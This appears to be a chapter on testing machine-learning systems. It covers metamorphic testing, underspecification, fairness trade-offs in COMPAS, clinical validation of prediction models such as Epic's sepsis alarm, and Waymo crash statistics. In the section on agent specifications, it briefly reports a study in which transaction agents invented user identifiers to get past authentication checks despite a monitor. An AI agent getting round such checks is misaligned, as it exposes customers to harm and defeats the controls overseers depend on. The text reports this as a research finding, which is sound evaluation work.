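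A correct program can violate a relation too. Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023), in *Bug or not Bug?*, tested a simple calculator with relations such as "multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 increases the result". Its addition function was correct but violated this relation in the 1 per cent of tests where both inputs were zero. Another relation, that adding the same constant to both inputs leaves the result unchanged, is true of subtraction, but addition violated it in every test. The corresponding mistake with images is to darken a photograph so much that no human could see the pedestrian. Someone has to set a limit on the darkening, which is itself a requirement, and a person usually has to check the violations to see which are real faults.

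In *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2023) used this method to test the camera module of Apollo, an open-source self-driving platform for real cars. When they changed the brightness in parts of driving scenes, the module detected obstacles inconsistently.

### Equal scores, different models

Metamorphic tests matter partly because models that score equally well on held-out data can behave very differently on other data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good held-out scores. The scores give developers no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

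To show this, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. They also repeated the last stage of training for a larger model, BiT, 30 times with different random choices. They tested every model on ordinary held-out photographs, strongly corrupted copies, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

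| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread in their scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, about one model in twenty would score below 15 per cent or above 24.5 per cent. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

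The size of the effect depends a lot on the test. These were the most severe corruptions in the set, and changes in brightness separated the models only slightly. On ObjectNet, which uses real photographs, the spread among models was about two times as large for ResNet-50 and five times as large for BiT as on comparable ordinary photographs.

The researchers found similar variation in medical models, though with less evidence. They made ten versions of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes, and the versions again differed only in random choices. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The new camera's test set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. For a model that classifies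 skin conditions, they checked whether accuracy within each of four skin types varied more than chance would explain. They found some sign of this for only one type (p = 0.03), and they call that analysis exploratory.

With underspecification, one training run may produce a model that works with a new camera, and the next run on the same data may not. A team that retrains a validated model on the same data therefore has to repeat the stress tests, even if the held-out score is identical. Underspecification differs from a more familiar fault, in which the training data lead models to rely on the wrong clue. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious spots. Retraining on such images won't help, because the ink still helps predict the diagnosis.

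The experiment also shows a limit of a common substitute for an oracle, which is to run two independently built versions of a program and look for disagreements. Pairs of the ResNet-50 models disagreed on an average of 16 per cent of ordinary photographs, although each model was wrong on 24 per cent. Both models must therefore have given the same wrong answer on between 8 and 16 per cent of the photographs, and a tester who looked only at disagreements would miss those errors.

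D'Amour and colleagues recommend explicit tests for every behaviour that held-out data cannot guarantee. A team can report results separately for each group of patients, test on data that differ in a known way, or alter single inputs and compare the outputs, which is close to metamorphic testing. But the team first has to state the behaviour it wants, because it has no reason to test whether a model works with other cameras if it never asked for that.

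### Definitions of fairness that exclude each other

Sometimes one word in a requirement covers several measurable properties, and a system cannot have them all. "Fair" is the best-studied case, and much of the argument has been about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. Fairness between two groups could mean that a "high risk" label is equally trustworthy in both. It could also mean that people who will not reoffend are equally unlikely to receive the label. Chouldechova derives a relation between these properties in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

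FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

The relation follows from counting people. A tool might have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 4,000 people, whose base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.2. In each group, it would label 70 per cent of reoffenders high risk. They would make up 80 per cent of everyone with that label, so one person would be wrongly labelled for every four labelled correctly.

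| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 2,000 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| Rightly labelled high risk | 1,400 | 560 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 350 | 140 |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |

The label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to receive the label as one in group B. Lowering group A's false-positive rate to 4.4 per cent without changing the PPV would mean missing 82.5 per cent of the group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. Better engineering can shrink the gap in false-positive rates, but the gap disappears only if the tool makes no false positives or the base rates are equal.

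In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of White defendants. If the tool had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

Some reply that the false-positive rate is a poor measure of fairness. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate can fall without anyone being treated better. If 1,000 people who will not reoffend joined group A and the tool labelled them all low risk, the group's rate would fall from 17.5 to 11.7 per cent, but the tool would still wrongly label the same 350 people. This is a good reason not to rely on the rate alone, but someone must still choose a definition of fairness, because a defendant who will not reoffend has an interest in how often the tool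 mislabels such people. Until someone does, one tester can pass the tool as fair and another can fail it without either making a mistake. Benchmarks for language models have a similar difficulty with words such as "harmlessness".

### Writing specifications for agents

For agents built on language models, researchers have put more effort into checking rules than into how to state them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026. Fifteen dealt mainly with verification, ten with enforcing rules and eight with specification, with one study counted under both specification and enforcement. The other six were surveys or background work. These figures count studies, so they do not show how many working agents have a written specification. The review also describes two systems outside the 38 studies, one for disaster response and one for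 monitoring wildfires. Neither had a safety property in formal notation, and both relied on guardrails and a fixed order of steps.

Five of the eight specification studies examine translating plain language into temporal logic, a notation for the order and timing of events. A typical rule is that an agent must authenticate a user before it opens the user's data. A well-formed translation can still be wrong. If the formula for this rule requires only that authentication happens at some point, an agent may open the data first and authenticate afterwards, and a verification program will report no violation.

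Such mistakes were common on Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced valid notation in 96.1 per cent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 per cent. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 per cent. Newer models may do much better, but checking only the notation would have missed most of GPT-4o's errors. A proof about an agent is also unreliable if the formula behind it has the wrong meaning.

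The review's counts are uncertain. One person selected the studies, and the team did not keep the individual screening records. When three of the reviewers repeated the search and screened 37 records, they found only 13 of the original 38 studies. All three, including the person who had made the original selection, rejected three of the translation studies as off topic and accepted ten earlier papers that the first search had missed. Without the three rejected studies, specification would account for 5 of 35 studies. The reviewers also rated their certainty in seven of their nine main claims as very low, the bottom grade on a scale borrowed from medicine.

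Once someone has written a clear rule, checking whether a system follows it can be quick. One study in the review automatically tested 18 agent workflows against a rule about human approval, and 55 per cent failed.

### Asking for less, or for something clearer

One way developers can make testing more manageable is to declare a narrower operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. The makers of the aircraft sign detector could restrict it to daylight and certain airports, and a hospital could approve an eye-disease model only for the cameras that produced its training data. Developers must also specify how often each condition occurs, or the failure rate has no definite meaning. They must also specify what happens when conditions change halfway through a task. For example, an aircraft can run into fog while taxiing, and the restriction is useful only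 if something detects the fog and warns the crew.

For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. It addresses harm that occurs even though nothing is broken, as with the car that waited a second before braking. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that could trigger such harm, including foreseeable misuse, and try to reduce the number of hazardous situations, both known and unknown. They must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and defend that decision. They also need evidence about situations nobody has thought of, and a list of requirements cannot provide it.

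Negative requirements specify what a system must never do. They suit systems with many acceptable outputs, because a tester needs to recognise only the forbidden ones, and a single violation is enough to fail the system. But they leave open what the system should do instead. Dantas and colleagues describe one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, in which a monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. Some invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. In another study, the software replaced forbidden actions with permitted ones instead of just blocking them. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its usefulness from 66.1 to 70.6. The two studies used different methods and rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable,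 but the results suggest that a prohibition works better when it comes with an alternative.

Finally, the people affected by a system can set the threshold, as the fire officers did when they said how much accuracy they could do without. But it may still be very hard to test whether the system meets that threshold. For the aircraft detector's limit of 2 misses in 10,000, a tester would need almost 15,000 independent encounters without a miss to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below the limit. The threshold also depends on who sets it. A court that worries about missed reoffenders and a defendant who will never reoffend would choose different error rates for the same tool.

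## Testing a model on data from outside its development

Once a team has decided which errors it can accept, it can test the model on stored data that were not used to train it and count the errors. Medical researchers have developed this kind of testing in the most detail, partly because hospitals record what later happened to each patient. Many of their models are clinical prediction models, which calculate the probability that a patient has a disease or will suffer an event such as death within 30 days.

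### From a random split to another hospital

The simplest test is a random split. Developers train the model on, say, 80 per cent of the patients and test it on the other 20. All the data about one patient must stay on the same side, or the model may score well by recognising people it has already seen. A single split wastes data, and its result depends on which patients happen to fall in the test set, so many teams use cross-validation instead. They divide the patients into perhaps ten parts and train ten models, testing each on the part left out of its training. In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the original patients, build a model on each, and measure how much worse it does on the full set than on its own sample. *Performance of diabetes risk prediction models* (2025) covered 97 models, of which 38 were tested with a random split, 21 with cross-validation and 18 with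 bootstrapping.

These are all forms of internal validation. External validation means applying the finished model, unchanged, to patients from another time, place or population. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that researchers should not refit the model at this stage. Winkler and colleagues illustrate a change of population with a hypothetical model that predicts infection after knee replacement. The model is trained on young, healthy patients at a private clinic, and a public hospital then buys it to use on much sicker patients.

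The test data must match the intended use. UK Biobank, a large research collection, covers only people aged 40 to 69, so it cannot show whether a model works for 80-year-olds. The model's inputs must also be available at the time it will be used, so a model that surgeons will consult before an operation must not receive anything measured during the operation.

### Ranking, risk and usefulness

Discrimination is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), or c statistic. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. What counts as high depends on the field, and Riley and colleagues accept that 0.6 might be high where prediction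 is difficult.

The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. A model that gave every patient twice their true risk would have the same AUC as one that gave the true risks. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. For example, about 10 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent should turn out to have the condition. One summary of calibration is the ratio of observed to predicted events, which should be 1. Another is the calibration slope, which should also be 1 and falls below it when the predictions are too extreme.

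Riley and colleagues show why one summary measure is not enough, using a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The model was developed on data from 2,188 patients in the western United States, and they tested it on 38,642 other patients from the same clinical trial. The AUC was 0.81 and the ratio of observed to predicted deaths was 1.01, which looks excellent, but the calibration slope was 0.72 because the model overestimated high risks. Where it predicted a risk above 30 per cent, the actual risk was roughly 5 to 30 percentage points lower.

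Many researchers sort patients into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compare the averages. That shortcut would have hidden the fault here, because nine of the groups had predictions below 20 per cent and the tenth combined all the higher ones. Riley and colleagues therefore ask for a smooth curve across the whole range of predictions.

The exaggeration may do little harm, since doctors would probably treat a patient at 40 per cent risk and one at 60 per cent in the same way. Net benefit measures whether a model improves decisions:

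Net benefit = TP / n − FP / n × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms, and t the threshold, the risk at which doctors would act. If they act at 20 per cent, they accept four unnecessary treatments for every necessary one, so each false alarm cancels a quarter of a correct one. A useful model must do better than treating everybody and better than treating nobody, which has a net benefit of zero. The heart-attack model did both at every threshold below 44 per cent. A second model, which predicted the return of breast cancer within five years, had an AUC of 0.71 but was no better than treating everybody at thresholds below 38 per cent.

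### When the patients change

A model can become much less useful when it is used in a setting where the disease it detects is rarer, even if the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of ill patients (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy ones (its specificity). Its developers test it in a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease, and family doctors then use it where only 2 per cent do. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients in each setting.

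| | Specialist clinic | Family practice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 69% | 16% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients, if doctors act at 20% risk | 160 | −6.5 |

In the family practice, patients would be better off if their doctors ignored the model. Its sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, so reporting only those two figures would not reveal the problem. In practice, these figures often change too, because patients in specialist clinics tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on medical AI and found that only about 16 per cent covered measures that depend on how common the disease is, such as the share of alarms that are correct.

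Other models fail in a new setting because they learned the wrong clue, like the skin-cancer model that relied on surgeons' ink. Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used public collection of medical images that includes cases of pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube to let the air out, and in 80 per cent of these cases the tube was already in place when the image was taken.

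A model that recognised only chest tubes would therefore find 80 per cent of those cases. It would miss every case in an emergency department, where patients have not yet had treatment and still need the diagnosis. It might also raise a false alarm for someone with a different tube in the chest, such as one from a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

A random split cannot expose this shortcut because the tubes appear in both the training and test data. Images from a second hospital may not expose it either, if doctors there also take most of their X-rays after treatment. The tester has to test the model separately on untreated patients, which is possible only if somebody has recorded who had a tube.

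### A sepsis alarm that missed two cases in three

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors recognise it early. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems, sells a model that recalculates every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company developed the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

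In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model's AUC was 0.63.

At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It caught 843 sepsis cases, about 12 per cent of the flagged stays, and missed 1,709. Doctors had already given most of the 843 patients it caught antibiotics in time. The other 183 had not been treated promptly, which amounts to one for every 38 stays the model flagged.

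Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures came from the definition of a correct answer. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign differently, and had dated its onset to when a doctor intervened. The model thus learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise as sepsis, and when. It also used antibiotics as an input. Like the chest tubes, they are a treatment that reveals a diagnosis somebody has already made.

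The Michigan team and Epic used different test oracles because they defined sepsis differently. The team's definition was closer to that of the US health authorities, and the team left out scores from after a doctor had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients and health systems.

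### One hospital proves little

Other external validations of the same version of the model had widely varying results, so Michigan's result does not show that it failed everywhere. AUCs ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost all the variation between the results (99.7 per cent) reflected real differences between sites and studies, as expected with samples large enough to leave little room for chance. Because the results differed so much, the average is a poor guide to how the model would perform at another hospital.

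A good result at one outside hospital doesn't reliably predict how a model will perform at another. This is the main objection to treating external validation as proof that a model works, and Riley and colleagues accept it. In their view a model is "never completely validated", because its performance can differ between places and groups of patients, and can decline as care improves. They recommend testing models repeatedly. Each success in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely, but a hospital can only find out how well a model works on its own patients by testing it on them.

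The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, worked fairly well, but its results differed considerably between health systems. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems after each had switched to this version. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

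| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at all four sites. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than at Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The differences in threshold matter even more for a hospital that wants to save work by copying another's. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases with Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14.

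These figures somewhat overstate the model's performance. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10 to 30 per cent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The table also counts an alarm as correct if sepsis followed at any time during the stay. If sepsis had to follow within four hours, it would take between 24 and 69 alarms to find one case. Each health system had also first tuned the model on its own past patients, so the study tested four slightly different models and is weak evidence of how the model would perform at a hospital that skips the tuning.

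Local validation is also hard for a small hospital. One with 5,000 admissions a year, 2 per cent of whom develop sepsis, sees only 100 cases a year. If the model caught 60 of them, that would be consistent with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. Hussein and colleagues report that only about two-thirds of US hospitals check their predictive models for accuracy, and half check them for bias. Many of the governance frameworks they reviewed recommend a silent trial first, in which the model makes predictions but nobody acts on them. This protects patients from a bad model, but the hospital still needs staff who can analyse the results.

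### How many models get an outside test

In 2019, a South Korean team found that only 6 per cent of recent radiology studies had tested their algorithms on external data, according to AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) examined 86 algorithms that had been tested this way. More than 80 per cent performed worse on the external data, and 24 per cent scored at least 0.10 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. Algorithms that had not been tested externally may well have been worse.

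Cai, Cai and colleagues (2024) reviewed AI models for heart disease in *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*. They searched the literature up to July 2021 and counted 486 models in 79 articles. That total includes 106 external validations, which covered 103 of the 380 newly developed models (27 per cent). In every case the model's developers did the validation themselves and published it in the same article as the model, so no model had an independent external validation. The articles gave a c statistic for 482 models but a calibration plot for only 90. Outsiders could not easily have validated 212 of the models, because the articles left out the code, formulas or settings needed to rebuild them.

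Reviews from the past year or so find little change for models that predict risk. *Prognostic Models for Incident Hypertension* (2026) found that 21 of 94 models (22 per cent) had some external validation. The diabetes review found 21 of 97 (22 per cent), and *Risk prediction models for enteral nutrition feeding intolerance in critically ill patients* (2025) found 36 of 115 (31 per cent). All three shares are close to the 27 per cent for heart disease. None of the externally validated diabetes models used machine learning beyond ordinary regression, and the hypertension review found no study of whether any model had helped patients. These reviews include many older papers, which could hide a recent improvement.

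The percentages also depend on what a reviewer accepts as external. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* (2026) covers seven models for an infection that affects dialysis patients. It counts one of them (14 per cent) as externally tested under its strict definition and three (43 per cent) under a looser one.

External testing appears to be more common in imaging. Eight of the 13 studies in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026) used external data, as did nine of the 14 in *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), which covers a common cause of blindness in old age. Both shares are far higher than the 6 per cent in 2019. Some of the rise is probably real, but both reviews are small and cover one narrow diagnosis each, while the 2019 figure came from a survey of the whole field. Twelve of the 13 breast studies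 were also retrospective, meaning they used images taken before the study began.

In the eye-disease review, externally validated algorithms were about as accurate as the rest, with a sensitivity of 91 per cent against 90. This does not necessarily conflict with the losses that Yu and colleagues found, because they compared each algorithm's results on data from its original source with its results on data from elsewhere, whereas the eye-disease review compared one set of algorithms with another. With 14 studies, the review could easily have missed a moderate difference.

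Models that hospitals already use don't have a better record. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found 56 such models in the literature up to January 2024. Researchers had externally validated 27 per cent of them and checked calibration during development for 32 per cent. Only about 11 per cent of the official guidance frameworks in López Medina's review both require independent external data and consider how researchers collected them.

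### Language models in health care

Data from "outside its development" is hard to define for a language model, which can answer medical questions without any hospital having trained it to do so. Developers train these models on so much public text that it may already include old exam questions. The clearest outside test uses real patient records that the model cannot have seen, but few researchers have run one.

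In *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, Takahashi (2026) sorted 247 studies by what they measured. A study could fall into more than one category.

| Property | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 143 | 57.9% |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | 93 | 37.7% |
| Control of harmful information | 23 | 9.3% |
| Robustness | 17 | 6.9% |
| Privacy | 2 | 0.8% |
| Security | 0 | 0% |

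The figure for fairness is probably too high. The coding scheme put words such as "concise", "comprehensive" and "acceptability" under fairness, so a study that rated how concise a chatbot's answers were could count as a study of fairness. The scheme also put "coherence" under robustness, though it has little to do with whether a model gives the same advice when a patient describes the same symptoms in different words.

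GPT-5 mini, a language model, helped sort the studies, and no additional people coded them to check its work. Takahashi reports a kappa of 0.985, but this comes from an automated check of how well the categories agreed with the type of metric in each study. It does not show that a human reader would have chosen the same categories. The review also included only studies with a numerical result, which may have excluded some security work, since a tester who gets a chatbot to reveal a patient's details may only describe how they did it. These limitations are unlikely to explain a count of zero out of 247.

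In an earlier review, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) examined 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5 per cent used data from real patient care. Almost 45 per cent tested medical knowledge, for instance with questions from licensing exams, and another 19.5 per cent tested diagnosis.

Moving from exam questions to patient records is a large distribution shift. An exam question is a tidy paragraph that contains everything needed for the answer and little else, while a patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, with an out-of-date list of medicines, two contradictory notes and a missing test result. For this reason, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) separated tests of knowledge from tests of practice in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39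 medical benchmarks. They note that language models now routinely beat people on licensing exams, but much less is known about how they do in clinical work.

Both large reviews describe past practice. Takahashi's search ended in January 2025, and nearly three-quarters of the 761 articles that were narrowed down to the final 247 date from 2024. Testing may have improved a lot since then, and the models have certainly changed. A hospital choosing a language model today would still need to test it on the hospital's own records, with the patients' consent or their names removed, and have clinicians judge the answers. To test robustness, the hospital could use the metamorphic method, rewording each patient's complaint and checking that the advice stays the same.

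## Simulation, road testing and formal proof in vehicles, robots and aircraft

A self-driving car's actions affect what its cameras see next. If it brakes half a second late, every later image is different, so a recording from another car cannot show whether it would have stopped in time. Researchers can test a model that makes predictions about patients repeatedly on the same stored records, because its predictions don't change those records. Developers of systems that affect their own inputs, such as self-driving cars, have to let them act, on a road or in a simulator, or prove something about how they will act.

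### How far a car must drive without a death

Driving on public roads is the most direct test of a driverless car's safety, but deaths are so rare that the test requires driving a very long distance. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

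Call the rate r deaths per mile. A fleet with this rate has a chance of (1 − r)ⁿ of driving n miles without a death, which is very close to e⁻ʳⁿ when r is small. The developers need a distance at which that chance is only, say, 5 per cent, so that luck would be a poor explanation for a run without a death. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below r. With C for the confidence, e⁻ʳⁿ = 1 − C, which gives:

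n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, the required distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same formula gives far shorter distances for injuries and crashes because they are much more common than deaths.

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Distance without the event for 95% confidence |
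|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million miles |

These are minimum distances, because a real fleet will have failures. If one person dies, the fleet needs about 435 million miles to support the same claim. The distance also depends on how much safer the cars are than human drivers. A fleet with a fatality rate 80 per cent lower than human drivers' would have about a three-in-four chance of driving those 435 million miles with no more than one death. If its rate were only 20 per cent lower, it would need about 5 billion miles to show a difference. Measuring a fleet's fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

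All these calculations assume that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing its software. Two models with equal test scores can behave very differently, as the copies of ResNet-50 did on pixelated photographs, so miles driven with an older version are weaker evidence about the current one.

### What driverless cars have shown so far

By 2015, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles, with trained operators ready to take over. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It adds about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

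The total is close to 275 million miles, but it does not prove that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report on federal crash records, describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell, and was hit by another car that drove away. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the rate of 1.09 for human drivers includes every death regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to count this one too. That rate also covers motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

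The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82 per cent, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. Clubic reports a difference of 55 such crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, chance alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

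These are the company's own figures, but two other comparisons also favour Waymo. A peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56 million driverless miles found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers, published an independent study. It compared crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026). Waymo had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

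Both studies had to account for the fact that people don't report every crash, while companies running driverless cars must report even scrapes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that the institute's researchers reviewed 736 incidents involving several companies' automated cars and kept the 22 per cent that a human driver would probably have reported. Waymo instead raises the human figure to account for unreported crashes, applying a correction of 32 per cent to injury crashes. Without that correction, its 82 per cent reduction would still be about 74 to 77 per cent, depending on how the company applies it.

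Waymo's advantage also varied between cities in the IIHS study, so, as with the sepsis model, an average across several places does not reliably predict performance in a new one. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the institute warned that the sample there was small.

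Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that new cars full of sensors should beat a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the comparison may mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a modern car. It matters less to pedestrians, because their risk depends on the cars actually on the road.

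The results also cover only Waymo. The institute identified 50 relevant crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but couldn't calculate a rate for either company because neither had disclosed its mileage. All this evidence came after the cars had started carrying passengers, so it cannot help a regulator decide whether to allow a new system onto the road.

### Searching for crashes in a simulator

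Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save a lot of driving by testing difficult situations directly. In scenario-based testing, they describe a short traffic situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, then use a simulator to vary details like the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance and the light.

Test scenarios can come from recorded drives, crash reports or experts, and each source has gaps. Recordings contain few emergencies. Crash reports mostly describe human mistakes, whereas a driverless car may fail in situations that people find easy. Experts can list only the dangers they think of. When developers replay a recording in a simulator, the other road users repeat what they did in the original drive, even if the simulated car behaves differently. For example, a cyclist who slowed down to let the original car pass will slow down again even if the simulated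 car has already stopped.

Testing every combination of conditions is impractical even for one scenario. Ten details with five possible values each produce 9,765,625 combinations. Testers can instead choose a few dozen runs that together include every pair of values, such as rain with darkness, and darkness with a pedestrian in black. These runs can still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and black clothes are all present. Even testing every combination would miss a danger that isn't among the listed values, such as a person carrying a large mirror.

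Another approach is to let a program search for failures. The repaired car from the earlier example waits half a second before braking. At 50 kilometres an hour, with the pedestrian 25 metres away, it stops with 4.3 metres to spare. The program tries 53 and the gap shrinks to 2.2 metres, so it raises the speed again. At 56, the car hits the pedestrian. The shrinking gap guided the search to 56 rather than, say, 46. Pass or fail results alone could not have done so, because the first two runs both passed.

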